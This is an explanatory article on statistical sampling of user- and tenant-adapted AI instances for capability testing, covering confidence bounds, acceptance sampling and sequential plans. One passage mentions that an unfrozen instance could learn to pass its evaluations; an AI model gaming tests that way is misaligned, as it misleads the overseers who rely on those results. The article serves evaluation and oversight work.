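# Sampling personalized and tenant-specific AI instances for capability testing

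## What is an adapted AI instance, and why is testing the released model not enough?

Before a large AI model goes on sale, its developer and sometimes outside assessors run capability evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test for abilities of concern, such as writing working attack code or giving real help with a biological weapon. The results describe the model as it was when tested. Many products then change the system during use by storing notes on a user's past conversations, saving procedures that worked, or training the model further on one company's documents. An *adapted instance* is one deployed copy of an AI system together with the memory, skills or weight changes that have built up for one user or tenant. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; a tenant is an organisation whose staff use a separate, shared configuration of the provider's system.) A provider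 with ten million customers may run ten million slightly different systems, all of which differ somewhat from the one the assessors tested.

Nobody can fully evaluate ten million systems. Survey statisticians and factory inspectors have long handled the same problem by examining a few randomly chosen units and inferring what the rest can be like. For AI, the quantity to infer is the *share above the threshold*, the fraction of all adapted instances whose true capability reaches the *capability threshold*. That threshold is the test score at or above which an instance counts as having the capability of concern.

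### How one released model becomes many systems

The May 2026 position paper *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) distinguishes three levels of continual learning by where a system stores what it has learned from experience.

At the in-context level, the system keeps the adaptation only in the context window, the text the model can read at once. A programmer who corrects an assistant's first two attempts at a function will usually get a third attempt that reflects both corrections, but a new session starts without them.

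Storage-based learning adds a store outside the model that lasts from one session to the next. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process goes through a user's past chats and keeps rewriting a memory of that person. OpenAI gives the example of a user asking what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, the model gives a generic checklist of parts, while with memory it names the trigger that fits the user's camera housing and flash. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler agent whose updates are easy to follow. The agent looks in its memory for a relevant preference, asks if it finds none, acts, and saves any correction. In the paper's example, a user named Kate says her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, gets a Coke, and explains that she wants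 tea when she is sleepy. On the third day she gets tea and says she now wants coffee instead. Kate's agent now behaves differently from other users' agents, although its weights haven't changed. Skills, which are written procedures that an agent saves and reloads for later tasks, also belong on this level.

Parameter-based learning changes the model's own parameters, usually its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) from live use, converts users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts the weights, runs the new version through its test suites, and deploys it if it has not got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes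 a personal agent trained in a similar way. A second model reads each reply from the user and scores the agent's preceding action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the system also uses it to guide training token by token. In simulations with users from different professions, the agent matched a user's preferences after about 10.3 sessions.

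An instance can be adapted at more than one level. *MetaClaw* (2026) presents an agent that writes itself new skills as soon as it fails at a task and retrains its weights later, while the user is idle.

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system has an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, and its answer to an input $x$ is a random draw from the distribution $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state keeps its starting value, so the input alone determines the distribution. If the state changes, the same question can produce different distributions for two people, or for one person who asks it in March and again in June. The state can change separately for each user or centrally for everyone, and this difference matters more for sampling than the level does. Composer's weights change several times a day, but there is only one current checkpoint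 to test at any moment, whereas Kate has a separate memory for each customer, even though each memory hardly changes.

The paper sets aside one-off fine-tuning that a customer orders, because it is neither continuous nor autonomous. But a count of the systems that differ from the tested one has to include models tuned this way. This tuning usually produces an *adapter*, a small set of trained weights added to a shared base model for one user or tenant.

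### What deployed products adapt in late 2026

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), Fazl Barez argued that frontier models were not yet learning in their weights during deployment at scale, and that this was probably some way off. Barez did not count memory as continual learning, because a provider can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. That is a good reason to separate memory from weight changes when repairing a system. The distinction matters less for capability testing, which scores the whole system, because a useful stored note can raise the score just as a changed weight can.

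Per-user memory is the most mature form of adaptation. ChatGPT has had some form of it since April 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a version designed for hundreds of millions of users.

Separate models for business tenants exist too, in much smaller numbers. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning*, announced in June 2026 as a private preview, applies reinforcement learning to a company's own data and workflows and keeps the resulting models and skills inside that company's compliance boundary. The accounting firm EY plans to give one agent tuned this way to 75,000 tax professionals. Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own* lists company-specific models at AT&T, Woven by Toyota and Alaska Airlines. Microsoft is also moving an older product, Copilot Tuning, to a new, skill-based version. *Updates to Copilot Tuning and transition to Microsoft Copilot Studio*, a notice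 reposted by the IT firm itelio, schedules tuning to stop by 20 August 2026 and the new version to reach general availability from December. Agents with fine-tuned models keep running in the meantime.

*What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) describes a more cautious way of spreading skills. In a preview from 24 November, agents on Microsoft's development platform learn reusable skills from real conversations, but the developer decides which skills go into the next version. The optimiser never alters a running agent by itself.

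The AI systems that differ from user to user in large numbers differ in their memories. Evidence of weights that differ between users comes mostly from research and developer tools. Apple documents a way for an app to retrain a model on its owner's device, but its example is a coffee app that learns to suggest a daily mocha, which is far from a frontier model. Baseten, which sells infrastructure for running models, describes a single product serving hundreds of distinct models across its users as still to come. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Barez's judgement needs one amendment, because weights now learn from live use in a commercial product, though all users share them and the company tests each version first.

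### The case against testing only at release

Assessors who report on a released model assume that every user will get that same model, both today and in six months. Pacchiardi and colleagues call these assumptions user and temporal invariance, and argue that continual learning breaks both. Barez describes a case where the institute tests a model M and the developer deploys M, but users encounter modified versions M′, M″ and so on. Both works give a similar example of how a dangerous ability might grow without anyone intending it. A coding assistant helps security researchers with legitimate work, and what it retains makes it better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

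The example is hypothetical. For the storage and parameter levels, Pacchiardi and colleagues call such failures plausible and argue mainly by analogy with ordinary fine-tuning, where training a model on one thing has often changed how it handles others. Vendors do report that adaptation can change scores substantially. Microsoft's human-resources department, for example, reports that tuning raised successful task completion from 13% to 87%. This is a showcase result on a harmless task that the tuning targeted, so it is weak evidence about side effects on dangerous abilities. However, it makes it hard to argue that an adapted system must perform roughly like its base model.

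Pacchiardi and colleagues regard testing again after each change as ideal, but infeasible where systems adapt often and separately for each user. If ten million memories each update once a day, the assessor would have to run ten million full evaluations a day.

Evaluators already test fine-tuned versions of a model, and versions without its safety training, before release. If the most capable version they can produce still falls short of the threshold, a developer can argue that no user's memory should carry the model over it. This argument is sound to the extent that the testing was thorough, and for some capabilities it may be enough. But it assumes that evaluators can draw out more capability in a few weeks than millions of users and hundreds of companies can add over years. And if the version they test does cross the threshold, the result doesn't show how many deployed instances have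 also crossed it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose test environments that put a system through long simulated histories, and monitors that forecast how an instance will develop. They want the environments to show, among other things, how likely an undesirable profile is under typical use. A probability sample of deployed instances addresses nearly the same question with histories that real users produced, so the assessor doesn't have to guess what typical use looks like. None of the works cited here reports a capability assessment based on such a sample, but the methods for one exist in survey statistics, auditing and quality control.

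### Population, frame, sample and bound

The worked examples use an invented fleet. A provider runs 10 million personal instances, each with a memory of one user, and 400 business tenants, each with one adapter that its whole staff shares. These are two *populations*, meaning complete sets of units about which the assessor wants to draw a conclusion. It is better to sample them separately, because a random sample of 1,000 from the combined fleet would contain no tenants about 96% of the time.

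The *sampling frame* is the list from which the assessor draws. Ideally it contains every member of the population once, but a provider's list may include accounts whose owners have switched memory off and omit models stored only on a user's device. It can also be unclear what the list should count. By default, Microsoft allowed every licensed user in an eligible tenant to tune agents under Copilot Tuning, so one tenant could hold several tuned models, and a frame that lists tenants would miss most of them. The invented fleet example assumes that this problem does not arise.

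In a *simple random sample* of size $n$ from a frame of $N$ instances, every possible set of $n$ instances has the same chance of selection. Each instance's *inclusion probability*, its chance of entering the sample, is then $n/N$. This is 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 personal instances out of 10 million, and 1 in 10 for 40 tenants out of 400. A draw is a *probability sample* if every instance's inclusion probability is known and above zero, even if the probabilities differ. A group of volunteers is not a probability sample, however large it is, because nobody knows how likely a person with a worrying instance was to volunteer.

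Suppose the assessor tests 1,000 personal instances and finds none above the threshold. The true share could still be 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 such instances across the fleet, because a sample of this size would miss all of them about nine times in ten. The assessor should therefore report an *upper confidence bound*, calculated from the sample using a rule that, over repeated samples, gives a figure below the true share at most 5% of the time. The 5% applies to the rule, so claiming a 95% chance that this fleet's true share is below this bound would require a prior assumption about how common such instances are.

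The assessor tests a *frozen snapshot*, which is a copy of the instance taken at a stated moment with learning switched off. Pacchiardi and colleagues do the same in their simulated histories, suspending learning at intervals to measure. Without the freeze, the instance would learn from the evaluation, and Barez warns that a system could learn to pass tests that way. Using a copy also keeps test questions out of the memory of the user's own instance.

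The snapshot has to contain everything that shapes the answers: the adapter, stored memory, skills, and the instance's tools and permissions. Exporting the page where users review their memories may not be enough, because OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail or source that the memory can draw on. An assessor who loaded only the summary into a fresh copy could test a weaker system than the one in use.

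Test results for a snapshot also go out of date, at speeds that vary widely between products. Copilot Tuning did not refresh its training data automatically. itelio's *Customize Copilot for your organization with Copilot Tuning* says that a company whose documents had changed had to retrain its agent, so a result could stay current for months. At Cursor's fastest pace, the model would be replaced more than thirty times during a week of testing.

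### Instances, users and use

"One per cent of the fleet is above the threshold" can mean that one per cent of instances are above it, that one per cent of people have access to such an instance, or that such instances do one per cent of the fleet's work. These three percentages can differ by a factor of several hundred in a fleet with shared adapters and uneven use.

Suppose, for this illustration only, that the 400 tenants have a total of 2 million staff, none of whom also has a personal instance. Personal users average one unit of use a month, and tenants' staff average five. The threshold is exceeded by 1,000 personal instances and four tenant adapters. Those personal instances all have heavy users, who use 100 units a month, and each of the four adapters serves 50,000 staff.

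| What is counted | Above the threshold | Whole fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,004 | 10,000,400 | 0.01% |
| Users | 201,000 | 12 million | 1.7% |
| Use, in units a month | 1.1 million | 20 million | 5.5% |

Four adapters out of ten million systems account for nearly all of the second and third figures. The number of users with access matters most if a single malicious person with a capable assistant could do the damage, while the share of use matters most if the harm grows with the amount of work that capable instances do. The share of instances is the natural measure of how often adaptation raises a system above the threshold. In the following sections, "share above the threshold" means the share of instances unless stated otherwise.

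The sampling method determines which of these shares a plain average of the results estimates. Picking from a list of instances estimates the share of instances. Picking from a list of people and testing the instance each one uses estimates the share of users. An assessor who picks logged tokens at random and tests the instances behind them will select heavily used instances far more often, and will get 5.5% from a fleet in which one instance in ten thousand is above the threshold.

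## How many instances must be tested to bound the share above the threshold?

Suppose a share $p$ of the personal fleet is above the threshold. One random draw misses those instances with probability $1-p$, so $n$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a share of $p$ at the 95% level, the assessor has to test so many instances that a complete miss would happen at most 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

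$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which the assessor rounds up to a whole number. If every tested instance turns out to be below the threshold, 299 tests give an upper bound of 1%, and 2,995 give 0.1%. Showing that fewer than 100 of the 10 million instances are above it, a share of 0.001%, takes about 300,000 tests. These figures assume that the full test never misclassifies an instance.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. The formula then reduces to the *rule of three*: if $n$ tests find no instance above the threshold, the upper bound on the share is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular disaster in their own operations and might take that as evidence of safety. An assessor who tests 1,000 personal instances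 and finds none above the threshold has an upper bound of about 0.3%, so in a population of 10 million, about 30,000 instances could still be above it.

Lowering the bound by a factor of ten, to rule out rarer capabilities, takes ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence in a 1% bound raises the number of clean tests needed from 299 to 459. This is useful when the assessor tests for several capabilities at once, because if ten separate bounds each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be far higher. Allowing each a 0.5% chance keeps that overall chance at or below 5%. This takes 528 instances, and the same instances can be tested for all ten capabilities.

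### When some tested instances are above the threshold

The *Clopper–Pearson* bound extends the calculation to samples that contain findings, meaning tested instances above the threshold. If the assessor finds $x$ of them among $n$, the upper bound is the share $p_U$ at which a sample would contain $x$ or fewer exactly 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\,p_U^{\,k}\,(1-p_U)^{n-k} = 0.05.$$

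When $x=0$, only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the zero-finding formula. The table gives the number of tests needed for three bounds, by the number of findings in the sample.

| Upper bound | Instances at that share, of 10 million | No findings | One finding | Two findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

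A sample of 299 has no slack at all. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a model's reliability on very long inputs. There, 299 flawless runs put the success rate above 99% by a margin of 0.00003, and a single failure would have lowered the bound to 98.4%. An assessor who expects a few instances to be above the threshold should therefore plan for a larger sample from the start. (Factory inspectors build accept-or-reject plans from the same counts.)

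The 5% error rate holds only for a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose an auditor tests 299 instances and, if exactly one is above the threshold, continues to 473. In a fleet where exactly 1% of instances are above the threshold, this two-step procedure would wrongly declare the share to be below 1% about 7.6% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the figure of 2,995 for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text, notes that an audit whose stopping point depends on its results needs a sequential method.

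Many software packages return a two-sided 95% interval by default, which can also mislead. The upper limit of that interval has an error rate of only 2.5%, so a bound of 1% would need 368 clean tests. Either a one-sided or a two-sided interval is fine if the assessor says which one applies.

Finding one instance above the threshold proves little about the share of such instances. The European Food Safety Authority's *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* (2023) warns that a survey that finds no cases can support concluding that a disease is rarer than some chosen level, but one positive animal does not show that it is more common than that. One finding in a sample of 1,000 personal instances is compatible with a true total in the fleet of anywhere from about 500 to 47,000. If the test is accurate, the finding does prove that adaptation by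 real users has produced at least one such instance, and the assessor can then study how that happened.

### Ten million instances and 400 adapters

For a large fleet, the number of instances to test hardly depends on the fleet's size, though many people expect it to be a fixed percentage. For the personal fleet, 299 instances are 0.003% of the total, and a fleet of a billion would need no more. The chance of a miss depends on the share of instances above the threshold, and removing a few hundred instances from ten million hardly changes that share among those left.

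Among 400 tenant adapters it does change. Suppose four are above the threshold, and the assessor has already tested 200 without finding any of them. The four are now among the 200 that remain, so the next draw has a 2% chance of hitting one, twice the chance at the start. The *hypergeometric* calculation takes this into account. If $D$ of $N$ adapters are above the threshold, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

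$$\binom{N-D}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With $N=400$ and $D=4$, the chance falls below 5% at $n=211$. So 211 clean tests show that fewer than four adapters are above the threshold, whereas the formula for a very large fleet gives 299. The saving shrinks quickly as fleets grow. For the same 1% share, a fleet of 1,000 needs 258 clean tests and a fleet of 10,000 needs 294. Searching for 100 instances among 10 million takes about 295,000 tests, only slightly fewer than the large-fleet formula gives.

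Veterinary surveys use this calculation to show that a region is free of a disease. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes a plan to test 29 pigs for African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste with about 5,000 pigs. If all 29 tested negative, the survey could rule out infection in 10% or more of the pigs. So few tests are enough because 10% is a very high share, and 29 negative results would provide little evidence about whether 1% of the pigs were infected.

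If an assessor tests 40 of the 400 adapters, or one tenant in ten, and finds none above the threshold, up to 27 could still be above it at the 95% confidence level. Showing at the same level that there are none would take 380 tests. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, observe that absolute proof of absence requires testing every individual with a perfect test, and consider both conditions unattainable for cattle. Testing all 400 adapters, however, is possible. An assessor who can pay for 211 full tests should ask what the other 189 would cost, because testing every adapter eliminates sampling error and identifies each one above the threshold.

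If some adapters in the sample are above the threshold, the assessor needs a hypergeometric counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) describes how to calculate exact intervals for the number of units with a given property in a finite population, and free software is available for the method.

### What a prior can buy

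A Bayesian bound does give a probability that the share is below 1%. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution for the share before any test, often chosen from the Beta family. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that one can read a Beta($a$, $b$) prior as the knowledge gained from $a$ findings in $a+b$ earlier tests. With $a=1$, the upper bound after $n$ clean tests is about $3/(n+b)$.

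A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It gives nearly the same answer as the rule of three, and Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that most other priors meant to express ignorance do not. One of these is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. An optimistic assessor might instead choose Beta(1, 999), which expects one instance in a thousand to be above the threshold. After 1,000 clean tests the three give these results:

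| Prior | Average share expected before testing | 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.19% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.15% |

The optimistic prior halves the bound because it has the same effect as about a thousand extra clean tests. It implies a bound of 0.3% before the first test, so an assessor who adopts it and then reports that the share is below 1% is repeating an assumption. A prior that gave a 95% chance that no instance is above the threshold would make the upper bound zero without any testing.

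Still, the flat prior is not neutral. It gives even odds that more than half the fleet is above the threshold, which few people would believe of a model that passed its release evaluation. Winkler and colleagues argue for stating honestly what one knows. In their example, none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new X-ray contrast agent. The rule of three gave an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, but a prior centred on the older agent's known risk lowered the bound to 0.11%.

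For adapted instances, the natural counterpart of the older agent is the released model, but the sample is meant to test whether that model's results carry over to instances that have since changed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) raises the same difficulty for automated driving, where small changes in software can shift behaviour enough to make evidence from an earlier version unrepresentative. It concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less testing. One response is to commit to only a few statements about the prior and use the least favourable distribution that fits them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this approach required roughly ten times as many trials as an ordinary Beta prior when testing had produced a few failures.

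For a first assessment, the confidence bound seems better as the main figure because its error rate doesn't depend on a prior, which could be too optimistic. A Bayesian bound is a reasonable addition if the assessor publishes the prior and the bound it implies before any tests.

### Why a thousand prompts are not a thousand instances

Researchers already use these bounds for language models, but they mostly sample outputs or prompts at random rather than instances. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one model and one prompt, sample many responses, and bound the chance of a harmful one. In their example, no harmful responses appeared at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the output is), but four appeared at 1.0. The bound therefore holds only for the settings used to generate the responses, even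 for one model and one prompt.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the zero-finding formula to sets of test prompts. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful output, the upper bound on the harmful-output rate is 0.57%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the same benchmark would still produce no harmful output 59% of the time. Kaur also asks evaluators to state what they count as one trial, and illustrates the problem with the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. This supports an estimate per prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response.

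The same confusion can arise between prompts and systems. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 cases in which language models translated a description into a formal design without a final failure, and derives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The cases came from a mixture of only four model backends, so the bound applies to further cases from that mixture but not to a fifth backend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers large deployments, but it predicts how the worst case grows as people send more queries to a single, unchanged model.

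Suppose an assessor runs 300 prompts on each of ten randomly drawn personal instances and finds nothing worrying. The 95% upper bound on the share of instances above the threshold is still 26%, because the sample size is ten instances rather than 3,000 results. Running more prompts per instance would make the ten verdicts more reliable, but only testing more instances can lower the bound.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a template for sampling a fleet. The researchers judge each prompt by calculating bounds on the probability that a model gives a violating answer. They then draw 300 prompts at random and use a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that are risky. For a fleet, the assessor would sample instances instead of prompts and run a full test on each one instead of calculating bounds. Because the guarantee in *BEAVER* covers only the weights that the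 researchers checked, an assessor of adapted instances needs to draw the instances themselves at random.

Sampling instances has one advantage over sampling prompts. Kaur warns that benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, so the results are correlated and 520 prompts may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. A simple random sample of instances does not require them to have developed independently. The provider's list is fixed and each instance on it is either above the threshold or not, so the random draw alone justifies the calculation. This method has problems when the list contains the same system more than once, as a list of staff who share an adapter would.

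Each instance is still judged on a limited number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose there are four milestones and the test records ten failed attempts at each. If every later failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support, with 97.5% confidence, a chance of at most 1% that the agent completes the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. An instance whose memory preserves partial solutions may be closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that no history of earlier attempts raises the chance of success above its level in the test, which may not hold for an instance that learns from its failures. Testing a frozen snapshot makes the result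 well defined, but the assessor should say whether the instance could keep its progress between attempts.

### Small shares and severe cases

For the personal fleet, an upper bound of 0.1% allows nearly 10,000 instances above the threshold. The number of tests needed barely depends on the size of the fleet, but the number of instances that may remain undetected grows in proportion to it. Two providers, one with 100,000 customers and one with 10 million, could publish the same bound after 2,995 tests each, and the second could have a hundred times as many capable instances. The assessor should always give the bound as a number of instances as well as a percentage. Whether 10,000 is tolerable depends on the harm, and it may be for a capability that makes routine fraud a little easier. If one instance could help its user cause mass casualties, even a bound of 100, which takes 300,000 tests,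 would offer little reassurance.

The count also doesn't measure severity. An instance one point above the threshold and one far above it each add one to the number of findings, and a clean sample gives no information about how capable the missed instances are. The assessor can at least record each score instead of reducing it to a pass or a fail. Two clean samples of 2,995 give the same bound even if every score in one is far below the threshold and fifty instances in the other fall just short of it. The second result is more worrying because a little more adaptation could push those fifty above the threshold.

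## Can factory acceptance sampling be used for a fleet of AI instances?

After bounding how common capable instances could be, someone still has to decide whether the provider may keep the fleet running. Factory inspectors make a similar decision about every delivery, using *acceptance sampling*. The inspector draws $n$ items at random from a *lot*, a batch that passes or fails as a whole, and accepts the lot if the number of defective items is at most $c$, the *acceptance number*. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, the main purpose is to decide whether a lot is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. For AI instances, the lot would be a list of frozen snapshots, and a defective item would be an instance above the capability threshold.

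The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a lot that is just bad enough to be intolerable. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a lot that is good enough. To control both risks, the producer and consumer agree on an *acceptable quality limit* (AQL), the share of defective items at which lots should nearly always pass, and a *lot tolerance*, a higher share at which they should rarely pass. A plan's *operating characteristic curve* plots the chance of passing against the true share of defective items.

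Engineers at the Bell telephone company developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) sets out how to give the buyer a chosen level of protection with the least inspection. The US military used the method on bullets in the Second World War, since test-firing every bullet would have left none to ship. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes how three sets of wartime tables and research were merged in 1950 into a military standard, MIL-STD-105A. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a later version in 1974 as ISO 2859. The military has since withdrawn its standard, but ISO has published a third edition of the first part of its own, ISO 2859-1, as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026).

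### A plan that allows no findings

Suppose the assessor sets the lot tolerance for the personal fleet at 1%, or 100,000 instances, with a consumer's risk of 5%. The sample sizes for a 1% bound then give three plans, allowing no findings in 299 tests, one finding in 473, or two in 628. All three give the public the same protection at 1%, but they differ greatly in how often they accept better fleets.

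| True share above the threshold | Chance of passing: 299 tests, none allowed | 473 tests, one allowed | 628 tests, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If no findings are allowed, a fleet whose share is a tenth of the tolerance still fails about one time in four. To pass 95% of the time, a provider would have to keep the share at about 0.017%, or 1,700 instances. Such a strict test may suit a regulator who wants to push the share well below the tolerance.

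Dodge and Romig knew that plans allowing no defects fail many good lots. In an example from *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), each lot has 1,000 pieces, the tolerance is 3%, and the factory's output is on average 0.45% defective. A plan that tests 75 pieces and allows no defects would fail 28.7% of these lots. A plan that tests 170 and allows two would fail only 4.2%, with the same consumer's risk of 10%. Because Bell's inspectors examined every remaining piece of a failed lot, the plan with the larger sample would also require less inspection overall, an average of 205 pieces per lot instead of 340.

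Full inspection of failed lots would also work for the 400 tenant adapters. An assessor could test 211 and, after any finding, test the other 189 and have the provider correct each adapter above the threshold. If exactly one adapter were above the threshold, the assessor would find it 53% of the time and run about 311 tests on average. Nobody can inspect the rest of a 10-million-instance fleet, so the assessor and the provider need to agree beforehand on what to do after a failure. They might roll back the latest memory update, for example, or switch off the feature for some users while they investigate.

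### Stopping early

An assessor who improvises a second sample after a finding raises the consumer's risk. A *double sampling* plan avoids this by setting the rule for the second sample in advance. For the personal fleet, one such plan starts with 311 tests. The fleet passes if there are no findings and fails if there are two or more. After exactly one finding, the assessor tests another 311 instances and passes the fleet only if all of them are below the threshold. The consumer's risk at 1% is still 5%. A fleet at 0.1% passes 90% of the time and needs about 382 tests on average. This plan therefore passes a good fleet nearly as often as the 473-test plan and usually needs fewer tests.

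*Sequential* plans reconsider the decision after every test. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced. The assessor chooses an acceptable share $p_0$ and an intolerable share $p_1$ and, after $n$ tests with $x$ findings, calculates how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-x}.$$

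With $p_0 = 0.1\%$ and $p_1 = 1\%$, each finding multiplies the ratio by 10 and each clean test multiplies it by about 0.991. If the assessor fails the fleet once the ratio reaches 20 and passes it once the ratio falls to 1/20, neither risk exceeds 5%. (Wald's usual limits are slightly less strict.) The fleet passes after 332 clean tests, or after 587 tests with one finding. It fails if a second finding occurs within the first 179 tests. On average, a fleet at 0.1% needs about 420 tests and one at 1% needs about 250, whereas a fixed plan that keeps both risks within 5% needs 628. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average at the two chosen shares.

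AI evaluators have begun to use these methods, and some of the savings they report are larger. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applied Wald's test to repeated runs of AI agents and needed 78% fewer trials. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) checked results in batches and cut the cost of scoring models by 80%, if the user accepts a margin of 2.5 points. But both papers sample runs or questions for a given system and look for differences of several percentage points. Under any stopping rule, a fleet needs at least 299 tests with no findings to pass if the consumer's risk is to stay at 5% when 1% of instances are defective. Early stopping therefore mainly helps to fail bad fleets quickly. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) adds that savings shrink when the comparison is close.

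Sequential testing also takes longer. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) puts the maximum saving at 85% for very good lots, but notes that testing items one at a time is slow when each test is long and many could be run at once. Full capability tests fit that description, so testing in batches makes more sense. The fleet can also change during a slow assessment, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) lists drift during an evaluation as one of the things that can invalidate a stopping decision. The assessor can avoid this by freezing enough snapshots on the first day for the longest possible run, then testing them in random order.

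### Using the measured score

Pass-or-fail plans discard most of what a capability test measures, whereas a *variables plan* uses the scores themselves. If scores across the fleet follow a normal distribution, the assessor can estimate their mean and standard deviation from a sample, and from those the share of instances above the threshold. About 87 tests are enough to pass a fleet with 0.1% of instances above the threshold and fail one with 1%, each with a 5% risk of error. The fleet passes if the sample's average score is at least 2.71 sample standard deviations below the threshold.

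The variables plan needs 87 tests instead of the fixed plan's 628, but this reduction depends entirely on the shape of the curve far from the middle, where 87 tests provide almost no data. Suppose 99% of instances score far below the threshold and 1% form a separate group above it, perhaps because their users do specialised work. A sample of 87 would contain no instances from that group 42% of the time, and the fleet would then pass easily. Engineers may have years of measurements to support the normal curve for a process that drills holes, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that have adapted to their users. A variables plan is therefore too risky as the main basis for a decision here.

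### Tightening and relaxing inspection

ISO 2859 and its military predecessor combine individual sampling plans into a scheme that adjusts inspection to a supplier's record. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of MIL-STD-105, an inspector switches to stricter plans when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. The inspector returns to normal inspection after accepting five lots in a row, but stops accepting lots after five failures under the stricter plans, until the supplier fixes the cause. If production is steady and ten lots in a row are accepted with few defects, the inspector may use smaller samples. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds the option of skipping some lots (Vandenbemden, 2026, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*).

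The switching rules provide much of the protection, but they need a long series of lots before they can work. ISO therefore recommends its separate sequential standard where both risks need strict control from a single assessment. A provider that submitted one lot per quarter would need two and a half years to qualify for smaller samples. By then, the memories stored for its users would have grown, and the early passes would be weak evidence about the current instances. Tightening inspection after failures transfers well to AI fleets, but relaxing it after successes needs more caution.

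### From factories to vaccination campaigns

Public health workers have used acceptance sampling for decades and call it *lot quality assurance sampling*. A lot is usually a district or health area, and a defective item is, for example, a person who missed a vaccination. India's programme against insect-borne diseases samples 19 people and calls coverage satisfactory if at least 13 meet the standard, according to the *Review of Lot Quality Assurance Sampling, Methodology and its Application*. Under that rule, an area with 80% coverage passes 93% of the time, compared with 8% for an area with 50% coverage.

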